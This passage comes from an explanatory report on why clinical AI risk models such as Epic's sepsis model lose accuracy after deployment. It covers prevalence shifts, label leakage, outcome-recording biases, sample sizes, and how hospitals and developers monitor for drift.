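| PPV | 30% | 14% |

Staff would get slightly fewer alerts than before, but only one in seven would be right, compared with almost one in three. The reason is clearer in odds. An alert multiplies a patient's odds of deteriorating by a fixed amount:

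sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.80 ÷ 0.10 = 8

When 5% of patients have the condition, a patient's odds of having it are 1 to 19 before an alert and 8 to 19 after. When only 2% have it, the odds are 1 to 49 before an alert and 8 to 49 after. The alert still multiplies the odds by eight, but the risk before the alert is lower.

The score has lost more of its usefulness than the fall in PPV suggests. For clinicians who would accept nine false alerts per true one, its net benefit drops from about 294 true alerts a year to 51. The 980 false alerts now cancel out about 109 of the 160 true ones. Clinicians who would accept only six false alerts per true one would now do better to switch the score off.

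The predicted risks also become too high. A score that used to correspond to a 10% risk now corresponds to a real risk of about 4%. The AUROC would not show this, because it does not depend on how common deterioration is. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed several models at different hospitals and tracked calibration alongside the AUROC.

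When more patients deteriorate, PPV rises, but the score also misses more of them. If 10% of admissions deteriorated, PPV would rise to 47% and the alerts would seem more reliable to nurses, but the score would miss 200 patients a year instead of 100.

A fall from 5% to 2% is large for an ordinary hospital. *Predicting acute clinical deterioration with interpretable machine learning to support emergency care decision making* split 118,886 emergency presentations at Salford Royal Hospital in England, from January 2015 to March 2022, into the earlier two-thirds and the later third. Between the two sets, deaths within 30 days rose from 3.2% to 3.5% and admissions to critical care fell from 3.5% to 3.0%. These changes were small even though the period included the pandemic, and would hardly affect the PPV.

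PPV changes more when a model moves from the developer's test to a real ward. Developers often test on a set with extra cases of the disease, because rare cases are slow to collect. Yousef, Attia and colleagues warn in *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) that predictive values from such sets may not apply to routine practice. If half the patients in a test set deteriorated, the example score would have a PPV of 89%. The buyer would see a PPV of 30% in the first year, even though nothing had gone wrong.

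### Changes that involve no patients

A model can fail even when the patients, their diseases and their treatment stay the same. The clearest case that Rotalinti and colleagues describe is a breast screening study by de Vries and colleagues. A small software update to the mammography equipment altered the images, and the AI system's recall rate, the share of women it would call back for further tests, tripled even though the AI model itself had not changed. The remedy was to set new decision thresholds for each version of the equipment's software, which requires someone to know when the version changes.

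A change in laboratory methods can have the same effect on a risk score. Suppose a score adds points when a blood value exceeds 120, and the laboratory switches to a kit that reads 5% higher. A patient whose result would have been 116 now gets 122 and the extra points. Rotalinti and colleagues class changes in measurement as covariate shift, since the recorded inputs have changed. But a recorded 122 now belongs to a healthier patient than before, so P(Y|X) has changed too, and the model cannot detect this change from the recorded value. In pathology, Yousef and colleagues list fixation, staining, tissue sectioning and the scanner as technical differences that can make a model work less well at another site. A laboratory could introduce any of these differences by replacing equipment or supplies.

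Changes in coding rules affect the outcome a model predicts rather than its inputs. When hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, the definitions of some diagnoses changed, so a model trained on the old codes could give different results under the new ones. Sepsis has several definitions, and models trained on one have done poorly at hospitals that use another. Pathologists also revise their definitions for grading tumours. Such changes can lower a model's measured accuracy even if its warnings are as good as before. If a hospital adopted a narrower definition of sepsis, some alerts that used to count as true would count as false, although the patients were just as ill.

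With generative tools, software updates can also change a model's answers. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, some months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of that is the ordinary variation between two runs of one model, so the figure is an upper limit on the effect of updates. Without updates, however, a language model lacks information about guidelines and drugs that appeared after its training, and Guan and colleagues warn that it may go on applying outdated diagnostic criteria.

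### A COVID-19 model in 12 hospitals

The pandemic was an unusually severe test of label shift. *A Prospective Observational Study to Investigate Performance of a Chest X-ray … Tool* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2021) followed a model that estimated the likelihood of COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The model went live in the record system of 12 Minnesota hospitals on 10 November 2020. The researchers measured its performance in the first week and again in weeks 8 to 19, which they divided into four periods with equal numbers of images.

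| Period | X-rays | Share with COVID-19 | AUROC (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 683 | 20.4% | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) |
| 1–11 January | 1,334 | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |
| 12–20 January | 1,334 | 5.0% | 0.66 (0.60–0.74) |
| 21 January–1 February | 1,334 | 3.8% | 0.70 (0.62–0.78) |
| 2 February–18 March | 1,333 | 3.5% | 0.74 (0.65–0.83) |

Sun and colleagues concluded that the model had not drifted significantly, and its ability to rank patients seems to have held up. But if sensitivity and specificity also held steady, the odds that a flagged patient really had COVID-19 fell by a factor of about seven between the first week and the last period. Doctors would then have had reason to give a flag much less weight in March than in November, even if the model ranked patients equally well in both months.

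The confidence intervals do not rule out a real decline. The comparison between the first week and weeks 8 to 19 combined could have missed a fall in the AUROC of about 0.06. Nineteen weeks is also a short time to follow a tool that a hospital might keep for years.

The model's accuracy had already fallen by more than that before the follow-up began. Its AUROC was above 0.95 on public image collections, a figure the researchers call unrealistic, and 0.80 on X-rays from July 2020 at the same hospital group. The further drop to 0.70 in the first live week probably came from a change in which patients were scored, and had little to do with the four months in between. The July test included all adult X-rays, whereas the live system scored only patients whose COVID-19 test was negative or not yet available, which excluded those with an obvious, confirmed infection. The model also gave higher scores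 to patients with severe disease than to those with mild or moderate disease, so it is likely to miss more cases at a hospital that sees milder disease. The PPV calculation above doesn't account for this. When a disease becomes rarer, the remaining cases may differ from the earlier ones, and sensitivity can fall as well.

### Risk scores followed for years

Guan and colleagues describe the largest study, in which Young and Steele (2022) used 1.83 million discharge records from the US state of Maryland, covering 2016 to 2018. Young and Steele tracked the AUROC, accuracy, PPV and sensitivity of four models over two and a half years. The models predicted, at the time of an emergency admission, whether the patient would die in hospital. The models remained effective for more than a year after training, and their performance then declined gradually enough for planned retraining to be a reasonable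 response. This is fairly good news for hospitals, but the study covers only one state and one outcome, and its records end before the pandemic.

The Maryland study also found that a standard test, ten-fold cross-validation, poorly predicted how long a model would last. The test splits the records into ten random parts, trains the model on nine and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each part has been used for testing. The test patients come from the same months as the training patients, so the test doesn't measure how well the model works in later months. Zhou, Chen and Lipton, in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, object that researchers usually draw their test patients at random from the whole study period. In their review of 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health, 21 ignored time when dividing the data, and the other two were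 unclear.

Studies with longer follow-up show that predicted risks become inaccurate sooner than rankings do. Researchers built models of kidney injury in hospital from the 2003 admissions of US military veterans and tested them on patients admitted up to 2012. According to Van Calster and colleagues, the AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, while all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. The rate of kidney injury had fallen from 7.7% to 6.2%, even though patients had become older and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. Those changes would be expected to increase kidney injury, so P(Y|X) had probably changed as well. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a thesis from the same line of research, compared seven regression and machine learning methods and found the same pattern for death within 30 days of admission, even with the more modern methods.

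The harm depends on how the hospital uses the score. If the event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over nine years and the example score's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its PPV would fall from 40% to 35%, which few nurses would notice. The harm is greater when a doctor compares a patient's predicted risk with a fixed cut-off for treatment, because the predictions are too high. Guan and colleagues also cite a study of five machine learning models for heart surgery in the UK, which found strong evidence that their performance worsened between 2012 and 2019.

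Other models have lasted well. Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model to Predict In-Hospital Mortality*, tested a model that estimates a patient's risk of dying in hospital at the time of admission. They built it on admissions from October 2014 to December 2015 and tested it again on patients admitted between March and August 2018. Across the study's 75,247 hospitalisations, the AUROC ranged from 0.84 to 0.89. Results on live data were similar to those on old records, with no obvious loss after more than two years. But AUROC only measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, and the veterans' models also kept their ranking ability while their predicted risks became inaccurate.

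In a more recent example from everyday use, the Mayo Clinic installed a model at six emergency departments between January and May 2023 to predict which patients would need admission. *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction AI Model*, a conference poster, examined the latest six months of data and found no evidence of drift. *Real-Time Performance of a Machine-Learning Model for Admission Prediction* describes what appears to be the same model, trained on records from 2018 and 2019. If it is the same model, it was still working after a pandemic that changed who came to emergency departments and why. But this evidence is limited because six months is too short to reveal a slow decline like the one seen in Maryland, and because doctors decide who is admitted, so a doctor who follows the model's advice makes its prediction come true.

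### A test of 128 combinations

The most widely quoted figure on this subject is that 91% of models degrade over time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which combined four common types of model (a regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) with each of 32 datasets, making 128 pairs.

For each pair, the researchers ran 20,000 simulations. Each one picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a randomly chosen number of days later. They then compared the errors:

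relative error = (mean squared error when used) ÷ (mean squared error just after training)

A value of 1 means no loss of accuracy. A value of 2 means the squared error has doubled, so a model that was typically wrong by 10 minutes is now typically wrong by about 14. All the models predicted well at the start, and the researchers left out data with abrupt changes in the outcome. Performance still worsened over time in 91% of the pairs.

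The 91% figure is much weaker evidence about clinical AI than its popularity suggests. Of the 32 datasets, 15 concerned flight delays at US airports, 11 share prices and two the weather in the Swiss city of Basel. Only four came from a hospital, and those concerned how long outpatients waited for an examination, not whether they were ill. The 91% covers all the industries together, or about 116 of 128 pairs of model and dataset. The 28 datasets from outside the hospital account for 112 pairs, so at least four of the 16 hospital pairs must have worsened, but the total is compatible with any number from four to 16. The paper also sets no minimum decline for a pair to count as worse, so the 91% may include models that declined only trivially.

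It is more useful to know how the models worsened than how many did. Some lost accuracy slowly. Others worked well for a long time and then failed quickly. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year before its errors rose sharply, while a regression trained on the same data stayed accurate throughout. In a third group, the typical error barely changed but the worst errors grew, which an average would hide. Some errors also rose and fell with the seasons. One weather model's errors had a much stronger yearly cycle, with higher peaks, when it was trained on three months of data instead of a full year. A model trained on a hospital's summer patients might similarly make more errors in its first winter.

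Several models stayed accurate for years even though their data changed. One predicted outpatient waiting times with almost constant error, even though the data contained outliers and drifted downward. Vela and colleagues conclude that data shifts alone cannot explain why models fail, that developers cannot rely on those shifts alone to decide when to retrain, and that the real cause of the failures is in the models.

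Their practical advice is sound, but their explanation goes too far. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same input, so its average error can change only if P(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, changes. The data in these experiments looked steady because the researchers checked the outcome for sudden jumps. But P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes for a given input, can change while inputs and outcomes each look much the same. For example, when the researchers retrained a model of waiting times on successive three-month periods of their own hospital data, the average age of the patients waiting sometimes raised the prediction, sometimes lowered it and sometimes had no effect. Separate charts of patients' ages and waiting times would not have shown this.

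A statistical test that compares this month's inputs with last year's may flag a shift toward older patients even when the model works well for them. It may also miss a change when a new treatment has halved the risk of patients whose inputs look the same as before. Detecting that change requires correctly recorded patient outcomes.

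## Why a hospital's own checks miss these errors

A hospital learns what happened to most of its patients, so in principle it could compare a model's predictions with the outcomes and notice when the model fails, but this can take years. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan reported that the model had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at their hospital.

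### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first version scored adult inpatients from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic built it on records from three healthcare organisations and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its information sheet. The Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 (12%) involved sepsis. Most of those 843 flags would have added little, because the patients got antibiotics in time. The other 183 patients did not, so about one flag in 38 was for a patient with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly.

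The two AUROCs differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a news article from the university's health policy institute, explains that Epic took its labels from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use inconsistently. Epic also counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that knew the AUROC but not how Epic defined sepsis could not have discovered this problem.

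Later studies found that the model's accuracy varied widely between hospitals. One covered more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between 2020 and 2022. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

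Changing the alert threshold did not solve the problem. EHRIntelligence quotes another study in which higher thresholds reduced false alarms but missed too many cases and delayed warnings.

### Predictions made before doctors acted

An accurate sepsis model is useless if it flags only patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues tested for this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), using 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the model's highest score in each stay up to a cut-off time, then did the same with earlier cut-offs.

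| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until doctors first ordered a sepsis test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The top row has little clinical meaning because it includes scores from after the patient developed sepsis. The bottom row stops at the first order for a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or intravenous fluids. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed one of these orders before the patient formally met the criteria. Of the patients the model flagged before that first order, about 5% had sepsis. Sepsis was about as common among all patients, so the hospital could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

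Much of the model's apparent accuracy came from the doctors' own decisions. Its inputs included antibiotics, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that the inputs contain information about the answer. A hospital that checks only whether flagged patients had sepsis will count such a flag as a success.

The AUROC of 0.47 probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it was. For patients with sepsis, the evaluation used only the hours before the first order, when the record contained little data, whereas for patients who never had such an order it used the highest score from the entire stay. Kamran and colleagues also tested a simple model that did not use doctors' orders, and its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 with the same change of cut-off. The AUROC of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, so the shortage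 of data explains only part of the drop.

Epic's spokesperson replied that several organisations had studied the same model in clinical settings with different workflows and reported that it improved patient outcomes (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). The model could help even if its alerts come after a doctor's first order, since an alert might still prompt staff to give antibiotics sooner. In one before-and-after study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts. But that study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care does not improve. Another study found that patients with sepsis did not get antibiotics faster when the model was in use.

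### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that combines many small decision trees. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained it on its own records. To compare the sites fairly, for each site the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

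| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | PPV at that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

These results are close to or better than Epic's own AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. The new version did nearly as well, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test. It is clearly better, but many hospitals have not switched. Epic said in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

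The new version still needs local checks. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases. The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the hospital counted them as missed, its sensitivity would be about 42%.

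A hospital can also get very different results from the same scores, depending on how it defines sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts for over five months, covering 198,494 encounters. The AUROC was 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality reporting, 0.89 under the research definition used for training, and 0.85 under a public health definition. The number of sepsis cases also varied by definition, from 2,366 to 5,832.

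The choice of patients mattered even more than the definition. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of those patients had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below a patient with sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC under the research definition was 0.75 instead of 0.89. It also dropped to 0.75 when the researchers included only scores from before the first lactate order. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance did not worsen significantly before doctors recognised sepsis. The scores from before antibiotics and cultures support this, with little or no loss, but the lactate result suggests that the new version may still benefit somewhat from doctors' suspicions.

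*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model's measured performance depends on whether it is evaluated once per stay or at every prediction. The study used 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals where the new version ran silently, without local retraining. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%. When the researchers instead checked every hour whether the highest score from the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight, the average AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. The model looks better under the first method partly because that method ignores false alerts that come long before a patient develops sepsis.

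Many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for hours after the first one to reduce the burden on staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour pause, the AUROC fell to 0.53, apparently because early false alerts blocked later true ones. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they acknowledge that muting can't make the alerts more accurate. A hospital that mutes alerts should therefore test the ones its nurses receive, since the AUROC of 0.86 doesn't account for muting.

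### Outcomes that are late, missing or selective

All these tests needed a recorded outcome for every patient. When a warning is for deterioration within 24 hours, the hospital can check it the next day. To check a prediction of death within 30 days, it has to wait a month and then find out about patients who died at home or in another hospital. If it reviews its results every quarter, a fault that begins in early March will hardly show before the review at the end of June. A fracture that an image classifier missed may be found only when the patient sees a different doctor, and the first hospital may never hear of it.

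Some outcomes enter the record only if someone looks for them. Suppose the example hospital's score predicted an infection that only a laboratory test can confirm. Of 500 infected patients, the score flags 400. Doctors test everyone it flags, but only half of the 100 infected patients it misses. The hospital then records 450 infections, 400 of them flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 89% instead of the true 80%. If doctors trusted the score enough to test only the patients it flags, the recorded sensitivity would be 100%.

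The research definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated doesn't count as a case. And if an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the record will show sepsis and the alert will look correct.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, because staff at all four health systems were receiving the new version's alerts. They found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch, and the hospitals had not changed their procedures. This is good evidence that the new version didn't add to the problem, but it doesn't rule out an existing effect, because the same hospitals had already used the old version's alerts.

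For generated text, the nearest substitute for a recorded outcome is the clinician's corrections, which miss many errors.

### When a useful alert looks inaccurate

A good alert can look wrong because it changes what happens to the patient. In the example hospital, 500 patients would deteriorate without any alerts, and the score flags 400 of them. Suppose nurses respond to the alerts and prevent half of those 400 deteriorations.

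| | Alerts change nothing | Alerts prevent half of the flagged events |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 200 |
| Missed patients who deteriorate | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Recorded PPV | 30% | 15% |

The hospital has spared 200 patients, but its records suggest that the model has become much worse. If *s* is the sensitivity without treatment and *e* is the share of flagged events that staff prevent, then:

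recorded sensitivity = *s*(1 − *e*) ÷ [*s*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *s*)]

If staff rescued every flagged patient, *e* would be 1 and the recorded sensitivity would be zero. A fall from 80% to 67% could also come from new equipment or a change in the patients, and the table alone can't show which. The drop in total deteriorations from 500 to 300 is a clue that staff are rescuing patients, but the total would also fall if the hospital admitted healthier people.

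Staff can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose alerts prevent no deteriorations, but doctors move 100 of the 950 falsely flagged patients to intensive care as a precaution. If the hospital counts those transfers as deteriorations, it records 600 events, 500 of them flagged. Sensitivity rises to 83% and PPV to 37%, although the only real change is that 100 patients went to intensive care unnecessarily. The two effects can partly cancel out, so steady results don't prove that nothing has changed.

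A silent run avoids both problems, because nobody acts on the scores. It is easy to arrange before launch but much harder afterwards. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of the sepsis model silently side by side, but the four health systems depended on the alerts to care for patients.

### Too few patients

Even with perfect records, a hospital needs enough cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. Suppose it wants to know whether its score's sensitivity has fallen from 80% (*p*₀) to 70% (*p*₁). It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of deteriorating patients it needs is approximately:

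*n* = [1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₀ − *p*₁)²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The result is 109, counting only patients who deteriorate. The example hospital has 500 such patients a year, and a subgroup that makes up a tenth of its patients has about 50.

| Fall in sensitivity | Deteriorating patients needed | Time for the whole hospital | Time for a tenth of its patients |
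|---|---|---|---|
| From 80% to 60% | 29 | 3 weeks | 7 months |
| From 80% to 70% | 109 | Under 3 months | Over 2 years |
| From 80% to 75% | 419 | 10 months | Over 8 years |

By the time the hospital has seen 109 deteriorating patients, a fall to 70% has already caused about 11 extra misses, and the hospital will still overlook one in five declines of this size. Checking subgroups also risks false alarms. If a hospital tests ten separate groups this way and nothing has changed in any of them, it has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

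Small hospitals face the same delay for all their patients. The Massachusetts study included two critical access hospitals, which are small and usually remote. Together they recorded 19 sepsis cases in five and a half months, using the definition based on Medicare's reporting. At that rate, they would need more than two and a half years to collect 109 cases.

A hospital can detect a large performance gap between patient groups even in a small sample, but only if it looks at the right measure. At the threshold that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, Tuttle and colleagues found that the model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 and only 35% in patients under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases, but chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that wide. The AUROC, however, was higher for the younger patients (0.87) than for the older ones (0.75), so a hospital that compared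 only AUROCs would have concluded that the model worked best for the group in which it missed the largest share of sepsis cases.

### Who does the checking

Most US hospitals with predictive AI say they evaluate it. Chang and colleagues give the following results from two annual surveys.

| Share of hospitals with predictive AI that evaluated it | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
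| For accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| For bias, at least a few models | 73% | 74% |
| For bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| After launch, at least a few models | Not asked | 79% |
| After launch, all or most models | Not asked | 58% |

The 82% of hospitals that checked accuracy and the 57% that checked most of their models for bias are shares of hospitals that use predictive AI. Since 71% of hospitals used it in 2024, the shares of all hospitals would be about 58% and 40%. Sources can therefore report different figures based on the same answers.

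Many of the remaining hospitals did not know whether they had evaluated their models. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" for accuracy, 21% for bias and 18% for checks after launch. For each type, only 3% to 5% said they did none. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, so "don't know" is not reassuring. About half of the hospitals responded, and those that take evaluation seriously may have been more likely to respond. Larger hospitals, city hospitals and members of hospital groups were more likely to evaluate their models for accuracy and bias.

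A hospital can also truthfully tell the survey that it evaluates models after launch when it does very little checking. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 specialists, mostly in clinical informatics, law, ethics and computer science. Nearly all of them knew that models can get worse over time, but the researchers found no example of a well-funded, structured plan for maintaining them, even at large academic hospitals. One informatics specialist recalled that about five years earlier their institution had monitored nothing and had then settled for a yearly check. Another described looking at a tool's performance "at some time point down the road" and comparing it with the published figures.

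The interviewees generally discovered failures by chance. One computer scientist had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The fault was in the laboratory system rather than an AI model, but any risk score that used those results would also have been wrong. A hospital that misses faulty blood tests is unlikely to notice when a risk score becomes slightly less accurate.

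It was often unclear who was responsible for checking the models. A machine learning researcher thought it was someone else's job, perhaps the hospital IT department's, but added that IT staff were already overwhelmed by old software. Others said that hospitals rely too heavily on doctors to catch a model's mistakes, which one compared to leaving only the goalkeeper on the football pitch. Hospitals also lose the engineers who understand a model to better-paid jobs.

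Owens and colleagues call this a responsibility vacuum, but the survey describes a similar arrangement more favourably. In 2024, 74% of hospitals reported that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Chang and colleagues compare this to banks, where operating staff, risk managers and auditors each provide a separate check. The comparison works only if each group has its own task. If a committee, a department head and an executive each assume that another is watching the model, it may get less scrutiny than it would if only one of them were accountable.

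Owens and colleagues also argue that some of the ignorance is strategic. Institutions are not always liable for harm they didn't know about, which gives them an incentive not to monitor. But the interviews more strongly support a simpler explanation, that hospitals want to adopt AI quickly and have few people to maintain it. The sample was small, and the researchers found some interviewees through personal contacts and recommendations. All the interviewees did some academic research, so they may see more of the problem than people who don't study it.

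Published accounts of AI projects contain little about oversight after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool once it was in use. Yesil concludes that oversight "vanishes" when the software goes live. That goes further than the evidence, because a team that writes up a launch may leave out later arrangements or may not have made them yet. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and also found too little continuous monitoring and a failure to test subgroups for bias.

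Hospitals can't assume that the developer is checking for these errors instead. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI-based tools had a plan for surveillance after launch.

### What incident reports can find

Hospitals have long asked staff to report errors and near misses. In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to errors involving AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reporting works well for errors that a person can see on the page, such as an invented dose or a summary that describes the wrong patient. One clear example may be enough for a hospital to suspend a feature while someone investigates.

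Staff reports are much less useful for risk scores, because a missed patient produces no alert for anyone to report. If the example score's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, it would miss 50 more patients a year, or about one a week across the whole hospital. Nurses on one ward might see two or three of these patients and have no reason to connect them. Nurses also expect most alerts to be false, even when the model works as intended.

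The pattern is even harder to see when the errors affect a small subgroup. One specialist whom Owens and colleagues interviewed imagined a tool that works badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse might notice a problem with one patient, and another might see a similar case months later, but each would think it was a one-off. Even a nurse who suspects the model may be unable to show that it caused harm, because the patient was already ill and might have deteriorated anyway.

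A network that covers many hospitals could bring such cases together if each report included the product, its version and the model's output. The network still could not calculate an error rate. Ten reports about a note-drafting tool might mean that it made ten errors, or that it made a thousand and clinicians noticed ten. Someone would have to check a random sample of the notes to tell the difference.

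## How developers can detect falling performance across hospitals

A developer whose model runs in many hospitals can find problems that a single hospital has too few patients to detect. The developer can monitor four signals, listed from easiest to hardest: the data entering the model, the scores and alerts it produces, its accuracy as estimated from its own confidence, and its accuracy as measured on patients with known outcomes. The last is hardest because someone has to record each outcome and pass it on.

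### Changes in the inputs

Developers can monitor inputs by comparing recent patients' data with a reference set, such as the data from the last validation. The simplest check is to count missing values. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. In all four, calibration worsened as more inputs went missing, but changes in patient demographics had little connection with it.

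One of the systems predicted transfer to intensive care. Its calibration slope, which should be 1, fell from 1.01 at validation to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78. Evidence from four systems cannot prove that the missing data caused the decline. But a developer can count missing values the same day, while outcomes for these systems took between one day and eight weeks to arrive.

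For values that do arrive, a common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check models of who will repay a loan. The developer sorts patients into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* ÷ *e*)

where *e* is a bin's share of the reference patients and *a* is its share now. Suppose a hospital's patients become older:

| Age | Reference share (*e*) | Current share (*a*) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a* ÷ *e*) | Product |
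|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| 65 to 79 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 is a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 is a minor one, and above 0.2 is a significant one. The hospital in the table would not trigger an alarm, even though its share of patients aged 80 and over has grown by half.

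Fixed limits like these are hard to justify statistically, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). One problem is that the PSI depends on sample size. Even when nothing has changed, it averages about (number of bins − 1) ÷ (number of patients) if the reference set is large. With ten bins, that average is 0.18 for 50 patients, which is close to the alarm limit by chance alone, and 0.002 for 5,000 patients.

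The PSI also cannot distinguish a change in the patients from a change in measurement. Switching to a laboratory kit that reads 5% higher would raise the PSI just as sicker patients would, so a person has to find the cause. Because the formula doesn't include outcomes, the PSI cannot detect concept shift, in which the risk changes for patients with the same inputs.

Scans can't be sorted into bands and counted the way patients' ages can, but software can compress each image into a few hundred numbers and test whether two sets of images differ. Such methods can catch gross mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated two months of monitoring at 100 images a day, and its method could detect a switch from adults' chest X-rays to children's.

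Subtler changes are harder to detect. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment with 239,235 chest X-rays that a Canadian hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. The model looked for 14 findings, and its average AUROC hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived. A test that combined the compressed images with the model's outputs detected the change in the data after a delay.

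Kore and colleagues rightly conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift, but their result also shows that a drift alarm can go off while average performance is steady. The steady AUROC is only partly reassuring, because software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports and COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings.

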